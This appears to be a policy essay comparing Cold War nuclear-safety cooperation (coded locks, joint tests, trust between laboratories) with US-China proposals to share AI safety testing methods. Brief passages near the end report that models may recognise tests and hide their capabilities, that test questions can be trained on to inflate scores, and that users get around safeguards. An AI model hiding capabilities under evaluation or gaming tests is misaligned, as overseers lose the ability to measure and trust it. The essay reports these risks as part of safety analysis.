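Bunn argues that personal relationships between scientists had often given the two governments a back channel for solving problems. In 2014 the governments closed that channel too. According to Hecker, they refused to authorize meetings between their weapons scientists or let them attend each other's conferences. The scientists complied. PONARS Eurasia, which is sympathetic to them, stresses that they had always put their national security duties first and could not have done any of their work without government approval. The governments had trusted them to meet in large part because of this discipline.

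The crisis also hurt scientists who did not work on weapons. Artem Oganov, a Ukrainian-born materials scientist who led an association of Russian-speaking scientists in the United States, told Physics World in 2014 that Russian scientists there felt under suspicion. His association was afraid to accept Russian money for its annual conference, and he was seriously considering moving back to Russia.

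Many of the friendships between weapons scientists seem to have lasted, judging by the Russian contributions to Hecker's book and his 2023 roundtable. But the contributors were mostly older people describing work they could no longer do. Michael Krepon proposed in Arms Control Wonk's *Doomed to Cooperate with the Nuclear Competition* (2018) that the two governments rebuild the relationship with a new joint verification experiment like the one in 1988, but they did not take up the idea.

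Trust between scientists made cooperation faster and more candid when both governments wanted it, but it did not let the scientists continue without permission. It could still help if the governments changed their minds, since people who know each other would not have to start from nothing. Hecker warned in 2016 that the goodwill would need nurturing. That advantage is shrinking, because someone who joined Los Alamos or Sarov after 2014 has probably never worked with a colleague from the other laboratory.

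## What decided whether technology was shared

Trust between American and Russian scientists may have decided what their laboratories could do together, even though it could not keep the work going once the governments turned against it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that trust did have this effect. He starts from a puzzle that also bothered some of the people involved. John Morse, the Pentagon official who helped start the safety talks with France, wrote in 1971 that he found it hard to understand why the United States had not pressed the matter before. He thought the country should work on weapon safety with allies at all times and with potential enemies "on occasions".

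Most scholars before Ding explained American refusals to share technology by what the United States stood to lose. Ding looks at the technology itself and whether engineers on the two sides already worked together. The nine cases give each explanation some support.

| Recipient | Technology | Tie to the weapon | Earlier contact between engineers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1962–63 | The idea of a coded lock | Loose | A few conferences | US described it openly |
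| France, 1970s | Safety procedures, missile advice, opinions on bomb triggers | Loose for procedures, very close for triggers | Little; an exchange agreement had lapsed | US helped with safety and missiles; no record of an answer on triggers |
| Soviet Union, 1988 | Measuring the yield of tests | Close: instruments sat meters from the bomb | Almost none between weapons laboratories | Both sides took part under strict rules |
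| Owners of Soviet-designed reactors, from 1989 | Training, simulators, fire doors | None | Mostly began after Chernobyl | Donors gave about $1.9 billion by late 1999 |
| Former Soviet states, from 1991 | Blankets, railcars, missile destruction | Loose | Some, from the 1988 tests | US paid, but got limited access |
| Russian laboratories, 1992–2005 | Material accounting, container monitors, dismantlement advice | Mostly outside the warhead | Strong and growing | Both sides shared; no sign of lock designs |
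| China, 1982–99 | Locks; material protection | Close for advanced locks, loose for the rest | Many visits, few joint projects | US refused locks, demonstrated material protection |
| Pakistan, from 1998 | Locks; fences, detectors, training | Close for advanced locks, loose for the rest | Very little | US refused locks, gave the rest |
| Russia, 2012–16 | Upkeep of security upgrades; joint research | Mostly loose | Twenty years of it | The governments stopped nearly all of it |

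### Weighing costs against benefits

In a 1993 book chapter on aid to new nuclear states, Stephen Miller, who directed the international security program at Harvard's Center for Science and International Affairs, treated the NPT as a serious obstacle to such aid. He argued that giving weapons information or technology to a country that got the bomb after the treaty's cut-off date would breach American obligations, "even if inspired purely by concerns about safety and security" (quoted in Frketic, Harrison and colleagues, *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age*, 1996). On this reading, the United States was freer to help the Soviet Union, France and China than Pakistan, which fits the record except in China's case.

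Frketic and colleagues, four American military officers on a fellowship at Harvard, thought the treaty allowed more sharing. They read it as banning help with controls that make weapons easier to use, but not with controls that prevent use. That distinction is hard to maintain, because a lock that stops an unauthorized launch also lets a government keep the weapon ready for an authorized one.

The officers wanted policymakers to check each proposal against domestic politics, existing policy, funding, American law and treaties. They also wanted them to consider how other countries would react, since help for Pakistan would affect relations with India, and help for North Korea might look hostile to Japan and South Korea. They were less careful in assessing the benefits. They called past assistance a success because no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident, but no Chinese weapon had done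 so either, even though China had no American locks.

*Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (Feaver and Niou, 1996) formally models this tradeoff. It assumes that denying countries nuclear materials makes those that pursue weapons anyway more likely to build unsafe arsenals. Denial forces them to work in great secrecy and with minimal testing, as Feaver (2014) explains in *Proliferation theory and nonproliferation practice*. The United States can then keep condemning the program and hope the country gives it up, attack, or accept the weapons and help make them safe.

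The best choice in the model depends partly on American preferences. A "purist" government puts stopping the spread of weapons first, while a "pragmatist" one will settle for a safe arsenal if it cannot stop the other country from having one. The choice also depends on that country's size, its friendliness to the United States, its tolerance for risk, and whether it has no weapon yet, has a weapon but has not deployed it, is deploying its weapons, or has fully deployed them. The case for assistance is strongest when a large country has already deployed its weapons, since by then neither condemnation nor an attack is likely to get rid of them.

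Feaver and Niou model US dealings with a small enemy such as North Korea as a signaling game, in which each government acts partly to influence what the other believes about it. Such a game can have more than one equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which neither side would do better by changing only its own. North Korea prefers the equilibrium in which no type of US government ever attacks, while the United States prefers the one in which no type of North Korean government ever deploys nuclear weapons.

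An early offer of safety help could weaken the American position in this game, because it would suggest that Washington had already ruled out an attack and expected deployment. That is a better reason for the Clinton administration to have refused to help Pakistan in 1998 than a general dislike of rewarding proliferation. Pakistan had tested its weapons but had not yet decided how to deploy them, so American officials could still hope to influence that choice.

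Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, point out that Feaver and Niou's model does not cover cases where the United States is unsure whether a country is armed. Their own model also allows a fourth response, paying the country to give up its weapons. They find that a government may be more willing to pay when it can verify what the other side has done, because it is then less likely to waste the money. The American offers to Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were roughly of this kind, and none of Feaver and Niou's three choices describes them well.

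The French case best supports the cost-benefit explanation. In the model's terms, Kennedy and Johnson were purists about the French program and Nixon was a pragmatist. France's arsenal had also grown by 1970, which would have favored assistance even without a change of president.

China is harder to explain. By the 1990s it was a large country that had deployed nuclear weapons for decades, so the model predicts assistance, yet Washington refused to share locks. Defenders of the cost-benefit view can answer that the fear of Chinese spying added to the drawbacks of sharing. But if they can add a new drawback whenever a prediction fails, their explanation will fit any decision after the fact.

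### Simple ideas and complex devices

Ding argues that a government's wish to help is not enough, because some technologies are much harder to share than others. A speaker can explain the idea of a basic coded lock in a few sentences, and the recipient's engineers can build their own. An advanced lock or an environmental sensing device (ESD) has to suit a particular warhead, and making it work takes tacit knowledge that engineers have to pass on in person. Their conversation will keep coming close to secrets on both sides, so they need to know which questions to avoid and to trust that the other side isn't trying to learn those secrets. According to Ding, engineers build this trust through robust technical cooperation, meaning a record of working together on other things.

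He tests the theory on four cases, using archives and 20 interviews. They can be arranged by the complexity of the technology and the strength of the cooperation:

| | Weak technical cooperation | Robust technical cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple technology** | Soviet Union, 1961–63: shared | No case; the theory implies sharing |
| **Complex technology** | China, 1990–99, and Pakistan, 1998–2003: withheld | Russia, 1994–2007: shared |

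The comparison between China and Russia is the most informative. Both had been American adversaries, were nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, and dealt with the same American laboratories in the 1990s. The treaty therefore can't explain why Russia got more help. One difference was that the Soviet collapse had put Russian weapons and material in obvious danger, so the United States had more to gain from helping Russia.

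In a comparison that Ding's table does not show, the Bush administration gave Pakistan fences and detectors but refused it locks. The same two governments were involved at the same time, so the difference must have something to do with the technology. But the administration's lawyers also objected to locks, so the refusal could be due to the law rather than a lack of trust.

Evidence from Russia is similar. A 1999 study by the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, found "considerable progress" in installing physical protection but little in upgrading the "primitive" accounting systems at almost all sites (cited in Talmadge 2005, *The Lessons of U.S.-Russian Materials Security Cooperation*). Building a fence takes less explanation than teaching people to keep accurate records of their plutonium, and a visitor learns less from it about how much plutonium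 there is.

The Russian case also exposes a weakness in Ding's research design. The laboratories mostly shared technology that worked outside the warhead, and there is no sign that they exchanged lock designs. In the Chinese and Pakistani cases, the main dispute was over locks. If the United States shared different technology with Russia from what it refused to share with China and Pakistan, trust may explain less of the difference than the table suggests.

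A fairer test would be a case where engineers who trusted each other shared a device from inside a working warhead. Britain comes closest, because it had exchanged weapon design information with the United States since 1958. Frketic and colleagues report strong evidence that the Americans demonstrated PALs to the British, who then decided not to adopt them. This supports Ding's view that close partners can discuss such devices, although the evidence is of a demonstration rather than a transfer.

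### Cases Ding did not use

The French case partly contradicts the theory. American engineers advised the French on complex missile parts even though the two sides had not spent years working together. The French had also already built and tested their triggers, so they needed only a hint about them. How much personal contact a transfer requires therefore depends on what the recipient already knows as well as on the device.

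The joint tests of 1988 show that strict rules can sometimes replace trust. The weapons laboratories had hardly worked together before, but detailed limits on what each side could see and record let them measure each other's explosions at close range. But those rules covered only one narrow task, which the negotiators could describe in advance. It would be harder to write rules for an open-ended conversation about why a safety switch might fail.

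Reactor aid involved a lot of tacit knowledge, and most of the operators Americans trained had presumably never worked with Americans before. Yet distrust between engineers does not seem to have been a major obstacle, probably because a reactor operator's skills reveal nothing about bombs. Ding's theory works best if limited to cases where tacit knowledge and military secrets are mixed.

Whether the United States helped at all seems to have depended mainly on what American leaders wanted. How closely a technology was tied to the weapon itself then limited what they could offer. Trust mattered most for work that was only partly tied to the weapon, such as storing and dismantling warheads.

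### Too few cases, and almost always the same giver

Four cases are too few to support firm conclusions, especially when only one of them combines complex technology with strong cooperation. Adding the other cases is of limited help because five of the nine rows in the first table concern Moscow. The United States was also the main provider in almost all of them, so American law and politics affected nearly every result. If Russia did help China with locks in the 1990s, that case would be a useful test with a different provider, but there is too little public evidence to use it.

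A deeper objection is that trust depends on politics. American and Russian scientists could visit each other's laboratories in 1992 only because their governments allowed it. The Chinese program stayed small because American agencies limited it and Chinese institutes turned down some projects. Trust may therefore be one way political decisions take effect rather than a separate cause.

Talmadge's study of work on protecting Russian nuclear material offers evidence for this. She concludes that the work went best when officials set the goals and found the money, while scientists built trust, made the technical plans and supervised. It stagnated from the late 1990s, mainly because bureaucrats in both countries took too much control. The scientists still knew each other and the equipment was much the same, so a loss of trust between them is an unlikely explanation. But her account also partly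 supports Ding, since officials got poor results when they pushed the scientists aside.

China is a current example of how little contact between experts can achieve without official support. According to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, strategic competition has "derailed" official American and Chinese engagement on the subject. Experts from the two countries still met near Beijing in July 2026, as part of an unofficial dialogue that has continued since 2018. RAND argues that such a record of engagement can be critical to later cooperation, and it may be, but so far the dialogue has not restarted the official work.

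Both explanations also fail to account adequately for whether the recipient wants the help. An American negotiator recalled that the United States was ready to tell the Soviet Union more about PALs during talks that led to a 1971 agreement on preventing accidental war. The Soviet delegates showed no interest, according to an article by Dan Caldwell that Frketic and colleagues quote. The Soviet Union probably had locks on its strategic missiles by then, so it had less to learn. Britain also turned down PALs, and Pakistan declined technology that it considered intrusive. In such cases, the technology would not have been shared even if the United States had been generous and its engineers well trusted.

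### When a lock increases the risk

Even a successful transfer can make an accident more likely. Frketic and colleagues call the trade-off between safety and readiness the most widely recognized cost of assistance. Its size depends on how the recipient responds, which a simple formula can show:

yearly risk = exposure × accident rate

Here "exposure" is the number of weapons a country keeps assembled, and "accident" includes unauthorized use. In a hypothetical example, a country keeps 10 weapons assembled, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident each year. The total risk is 10 × 1/10,000, or 0.1 percent a year. A lock that cuts each weapon's risk to 1 in 50,000 lowers the total to 0.02 percent.

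If the lock makes the country's generals confident enough to keep 50 weapons assembled, the risk goes back up to 0.1 percent. With 80 weapons it reaches 0.16 percent, 60 percent higher than before the country had locks. In general, a fivefold improvement in safety raises the total risk if exposure grows more than fivefold.

The margin is smaller if the lock prevents only some kinds of accident. Suppose half the original risk comes from unauthorized use, which the lock cuts to a fifth, and half from fires and crashes, which it does not affect. The accident rate per weapon then falls only to 60 percent of what it was (50 + 50/5). Going from 10 assembled weapons to 17 would cancel the benefit. A state that supplies a lock may therefore need to offer help with fire and crash safety too.

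These calculations count only the extra exposure that the lock causes. If the country was going to assemble 80 weapons anyway, its risk without the lock would have been 0.8 percent, and the lock prevents four-fifths of that. The Soviet move to armed missiles in silos probably did not depend on locks, so it may have been such a case. Pakistan stored its weapons in parts, so American officials had more reason to fear that a lock would lead it to assemble them.

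### Leaks through trusted colleagues

The contacts that help engineers share safety knowledge also give them more chances to reveal secrets. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each meeting independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking an important secret. Over 100 meetings, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Experienced colleagues may be better at avoiding dangerous subjects, which would lower the chance per meeting. But they also meet more often, and people tend to talk more freely with friends.

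Some useful information isn't classified, such as how to run a laboratory, which Hecker thinks Chinese visitors wanted to learn. A recipient can also pass what it learns to a third country, which was one reason for American officials to worry about China's request for locks.

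## Proposals to share AI safety methods with rivals

People have proposed the same kind of sharing for AI despite the risk of leaks. In 2020 Jason Matheny, who then ran a research center on emerging technology at Georgetown University, called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". He also sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up to advise the government. In its final report in 2021, the commission recommended talks with Russia and China about how AI might make a crisis more dangerous. It also wanted both countries to promise that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. But in the same report, it urged the government to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

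Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They could agree to this without explaining anything about their countries' technology. Matheny's phrase suggests something harder, safety engineering that one country could give to another.

### What would a lock for AI be?

A literal AI version of the permissive action link (PAL) would stop people from running a powerful model without permission. A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies the file can run the model on his own computers. One proposed defense is to keep the weights inside tamper-resistant hardware. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues suggest in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that rivals could develop standards for such protection together while keeping their actual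 security measures secret. They warn that this work must not reveal weaknesses in systems that either side already uses. American officials had the same worry about the tamper protection in their later PALs.

A lock on a model's weights would not stop the model from doing something unintended when its own developers run it. Most proposals therefore treat the PAL as a loose metaphor for any safety method that a rival could adopt without learning to build a more powerful model. Tests, monitoring systems and inspection methods could all qualify, but some would reveal much more than others.

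### Four risks and four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues tried to sort out which AI safety methods rivals could share. The group of 22 includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and researchers at Oxford, Stanford and RAND, but nobody at a Chinese institution. They cite the 1960s locks on nuclear weapons (PALs) and the 1988 joint tests as precedents. They write that the United States shared "basic designs" for PALs with the Soviet Union, but American officials seem only to have described the idea.

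They consider four risks of working with a rival on AI safety:

- The work could make AI systems more capable everywhere (capability spillover).
- It could help the rival more than the country in the lead.
- It could expose secrets about something other than AI. To estimate what an AI hacker could do to a country's power grid, for example, researchers may need to know a lot about the grid.
- It could give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

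They then rate four areas of research against these risks:

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Advantage to the rival | Exposure of other secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
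| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research. It rates worst because people can use the same computers to build something dangerous. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system. A developer might say that it trained a model on a particular dataset or used less than a certain amount of computing power. Checking such a claim does not improve the model, and the two sides can decide in advance what the inspectors may measure. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

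Some risk remains. An inspector who visits a data center to count chips will also see how the building is guarded. A country that helps design a verification tool could build in a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. The proposed remedy is to develop the tool in public and pay outsiders to find flaws. This remedy was not available for nuclear locks, because Pakistan could not realistically have asked outsiders to check a classified American device for a kill switch.

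Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as companies' safety frameworks for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. They rate lowest on every risk because they mostly record what everyone involved already knows. Both countries have material to start from. Western companies have published safety frameworks, and a think tank under China's industry ministry has issued voluntary commitments, which 17 companies signed in the first round.

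These ratings are the judgments of Bucknall and colleagues, who rated only risks and did not try to compare benefits. A document that records common knowledge can't teach either side much, so the safest option may also be one of the least useful. But an engineer at a Chinese company who wants more time for testing could still use it to show that American competitors do the same tests, much as a Soviet official who wanted locks could point to the American ones.

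### What would a testing exchange involve?

The proposal governments have taken up is to compare methods for testing a model before its release. It falls partly under protocols and partly under evaluations. If each government wants to know whether a new model can break into computer networks, its testers have to decide what result would be alarming, write hacking tasks, and then get the model to perform as well as it can.

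This last step is called elicitation. A model may fail at a task when a tester asks plainly but succeed when the tester asks in a better way. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. Developers have since written this instruction into some of their products.

Elicitation is therefore awkward to share, because a technique that reveals the worst a model can do may also make the model more capable. But without elicitation, the rest of the test can mislead. In a hypothetical example, a government requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve half of a set of hacking tasks, and a model has a 20 percent chance of solving each task on any one attempt. A tester who allows one attempt per task will see the model solve about 20 percent of them and approve it without the safeguards, even though it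 would solve about 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵) if given five independent attempts at each.

Allowing five attempts is no secret, and either side could safely recommend it. The newest instructions and tools are a different matter. Bucknall and colleagues do not set out what each side would hand over, but their analysis points to a division something like this:

| Part of the test | Could hand over | Would probably hold back |
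|---|---|---|
| Dangers to look for | The list, and the results that would delay a release | Intelligence about real threats |
| Tasks | A few samples | The full set, and expert knowledge about weapons or hacking |
| Software for running tests | Public tools, such as Britain's Inspect | Details of the testers' own networks |
| Elicitation | Well-known techniques | The newest techniques |
| Results | General lessons | Scores of unreleased models |
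| The model | Perhaps nothing | The weights |

Both sides benefit from keeping most of a safety test's questions secret, because a model trained on the questions will score well without being any safer. Early experiments suggest that a tester can run secret questions on a model inside a sealed computing environment. In principle, a Chinese company could have its model tested on American questions without seeing them, though both sides would have to trust the computer.

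China could contribute too. Testing a model in many languages takes people who know those languages, and Chinese testers could find failures in American models that English speakers would miss. China might still gain more from the exchange overall, because American testers can already examine the models whose weights Chinese companies have published, while Chinese testers can't do the same with American models whose weights are secret.

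A set of hacking tasks also helps anyone trying to build a model that is better at hacking to measure their progress. Bucknall and colleagues suggest concentrating on less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model gives false or biased answers. That would be safe, but it would leave out many of the dangers that make a rival's AI worrying.

Neither side would also know from the exchange whether the other used the tests, just as the United States could not have known whether a rival kept a donated lock switched on. Researchers are working on cryptographic methods to prove that a reported test result is genuine. The American and British governments avoided the problem in 2024 by testing an OpenAI model together before its release, but they were close allies.

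### The agreement of September 2026

American and Chinese researchers have cooperated far more than their governments have. American AI safety researchers have worked more often with Chinese researchers than with those of any other foreign country since 2017, by Bucknall and colleagues' count. The two governments held one meeting dedicated to AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and planned others.

The current US-China talks on AI grew out of trade negotiations. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, in New York. China's commerce ministry described this as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). This arrangement gives AI the attention of senior officials, but it could also turn safety talks into something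 to bargain with, as happened in 1974 when American officials planned to slow their safety talks with France because of an energy dispute.

Bessent said he wanted the two sides to agree on the main risks, and mentioned runaway AI agents and non-state hackers. Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that he also discussed a runaway hacking attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI tools. He blamed OpenAI's management for the attack and said the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked.

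A few days later Xi visited Washington, and he and President Trump approved two measures. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on both. One is a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. The other is a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The fact sheet uses Trump's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence". The White House said both countries had agreed to use it, but Chinese officials still say "artificial intelligence".

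Nobody has explained publicly what counts as an incident. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might qualify, or it might look like an internal American matter. Bucknall and colleagues had recommended starting with a common definition, which would also have been one of the easier things to agree on. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November the two governments still had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

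Lonergan classes both measures as confidence-building, not arms control. They are voluntary, have no enforcement or verification, and would not slow AI development in either country. This made them easy to accept, but it also means either government can ignore them.

### What happened in Shenzhen

At a dinner in New York on 10 November, Bessent went further than the September agreement, saying the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

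China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. According to the summary in iFeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), he called for wider cooperation in trade, technology and culture but did not address testing.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Xi asked for more coordination to guard against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the official Chinese account in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump called for cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The account mentions no agreement on testing.

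The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. This extends the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons to other military operations, but like that promise, it does not require either side to hand anything over. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which reports his interview, does not mention an exchange of testing methods.

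It is unclear whether that exchange took place in November. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the summit may have replaced it. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, said that progress was easier on farm trade than on AI, and that starting with something easy could build trust.

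### Supporters and skeptics

Supporters say that an accident with one country's AI could harm people in the other, so each country benefits if its rival tests its AI carefully. Bessent argues that the two countries can cooperate on this and still compete. But he has also called the American technological lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks.

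These positions conflict more than he admits. American testing methods would help if the main danger is that a Chinese company will release a model it does not understand. But if the main danger is a deliberate attack on American networks using a Chinese model, better tests could help the attacker choose a model. In that case, anything that narrows the American lead would also weaken the defense Bessent prefers. Whether sharing makes sense depends largely on which danger is greater, and American officials have discussed both without saying which is.

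Trump's objection is broader. He has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could control or stifle the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His position doesn't rule out comparing notes on how to test a model, but it makes turning those notes into a shared standard hard. The area that Bucknall and colleagues rate as safest therefore faces the most open political opposition.

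Chinese officials say they want shared standards. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that in October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed that China and the United States discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". In September a foreign ministry spokesman had welcomed the dialogue with Washington but insisted that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). One objection to shared standards is that countries use them to favor their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues agree that Chinese companies and officials have sometimes done this in telecommunications, but consider it the exception.

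The two governments also mean somewhat different things by a safe model. Lonergan notes that Chinese leaders see AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's hold on power as well as to international security. Chinese regulators make companies test public chatbots for politically unacceptable answers, a practice that American officials would not want to copy.

Chinese and Western academics who met in Venice in 2024 agreed that verification was a good subject for joint research. Bucknall and colleagues, two of whom work for the Safe AI Forum, cite this meeting as an example of proposed cooperation on verification. The forum organizes the series of meetings that included the one in Venice.

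Some want to go beyond comparing methods. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Any common requirements they agreed on might resemble the global regulation that Trump had opposed in Shenzhen five days earlier.

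## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Common requirements would be easier to agree on if AI had something like the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that comes as a finished device and makes a nuclear weapon safer without making it more powerful, although its owner may keep weapons at higher readiness because of it. By contrast, many AI safety methods change the model itself, and some make it more capable.

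### Capability spillover

Capability spillover is a gain in what an AI system can do that comes from work meant to make it safer. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a project of OpenAI's alignment team, applied it to GPT-3. That model had learned to predict the next word of web pages, and it often made up facts or ignored what users wanted. The team hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

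1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings.
3. The first model answered about 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored the answers. Training then adjusted the first model to earn higher scores.

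The result was safer in some ways. On tasks that required every fact to come from a supplied text, the trained model made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It also wrote about a quarter fewer toxic answers when told to be respectful. But the training made the model much more useful too, which no lock has ever done for a nuclear weapon. People preferred answers from a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. By that measure, training helped more than making the model over 100 times larger.

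For a rival, it may not matter much whether a method adds ability or makes existing ability easier to use. One could argue that RLHF did not add ability, because GPT-3 could already do many of the same tasks if users worded their requests carefully, and the RLHF-trained model did worse on some reading tests. Researchers call such losses an "alignment tax". *R-Align* (2026) found them in a newer model, where RLHF improved general conversation but often hurt science and programming. *R-Align* also reports a better reward model that avoids most of the loss, and a rival that received it would get a more capable system.

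More recent safety training shows a similar overlap. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5 percent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests than a model trained with the same computing power but without those conversations. It also gave better answers about health, even when the added conversations left out health and science. The health answers improved most in factual accuracy, avoiding errors and giving clinically appropriate guidance, which Jagadeesh and colleagues take as a sign of better judgment and not just more hedging or refusing. More accurate medical advice makes a model both safer and more useful as a product.

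It can be hard to measure safety separately from capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave dozens of models a general capability score based on 12 standard tests, then checked how closely safety scores followed it. Two popular measures of alignment with human preferences had correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 with capability, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. A laboratory could therefore raise its "alignment" score just by training a bigger model. But Ren and colleagues mention some safety methods that made models harder to fool without making them generally more capable, so spillover isn't universal. The comparison with a lock works better for those methods.

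Spillover also makes a rival more likely to use a safety method, because the method improves the rival's products. That same improvement is a reason not to share it. Locks lacked this appeal, since a commander gained nothing from a lock and risked having it jam. The *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* urged researchers to develop safety techniques so good that everyone would want them, as happened with RLHF.

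RLHF is no longer worth guarding because developers everywhere use it. According to *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), they increasingly use reinforcement learning to build capabilities directly, by rewarding answers that can be checked automatically. It is harder to decide whether to share newer methods, whose side effects nobody knows yet. Some alignment researchers accept that risk. The LessWrong post *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues that such effects are small compared with the safety benefit of its authors' work. That may be right for the world as a whole, but a government competing with China also cares who gets the extra capability.

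Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its answers, is one of these uncertain cases. RAND notes that a few interpretability discoveries have inspired more efficient model designs, which are especially useful to Chinese developers who can't buy enough advanced chips. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, describes researchers adding a "steering vector" to a model's internal signals to make it reason better. In one experiment it cites, a model with a single trained vector reasoned as well as models that had gone through full reinforcement learning. But *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports a small experiment in which strengthening any of three features that seemed connected with reasoning lowered a model's score on a science test. Two of the features also lowered its score on a mathematics test, and the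 third left it unchanged.

### Does the giver have anything reliable to give?

In 1962 American engineers knew how to build a basic coded switch, and they could check that it stayed shut without the right code. Nobody has an equivalent for AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) summarizes the views of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It reports that AI models now beat PhD-level experts on some tests of skills that could help someone misuse biology or chemistry, and that users can consistently get around the safeguards on such models. It also warns that a model may realize it is being tested and hide what it can do, whereas a switch works the same way on a test bench as in a bomber unless someone has built a hidden kill switch into it.

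Weapons engineers can also calculate the chance that two independent switches will both fail by multiplying their failure rates. AI developers can't do this for two safeguards because they don't know the failure rate of either one, and safeguards built from similar models may well fail on the same input.

The published evidence is often thin as well. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) examined ten papers in a pilot study and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its main claim. Ten papers can't represent a whole field, but a Chinese company would still be sensible to repeat an American experiment before relying on it.

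Poor AI safety methods can still be worth sharing. The first PALs were poor too, but they were better than a sentry with a carbine. Casper and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. American researchers could also give Chinese ones negative guidance by telling them which approaches had failed, which might save them months.

The risk is that the recipient trusts a weak method too much. RAND worries that American help could lead China to put "marginally safer but still unreliable" AI into military systems, where a mistake might start a crisis. This is the old moral hazard argument about locks on nuclear weapons, but it is more serious for AI because a general who relied on a good lock was relying on something that worked.

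### What is already public

American weapons engineers kept most of their work secret, while AI safety researchers publish much of theirs. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that the conferences it covers accepted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent of all papers accepted in 2025. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that leading companies and universities produced 1,178 papers on safety and reliability between January 2020 and March 2025, 383 of them from the companies.

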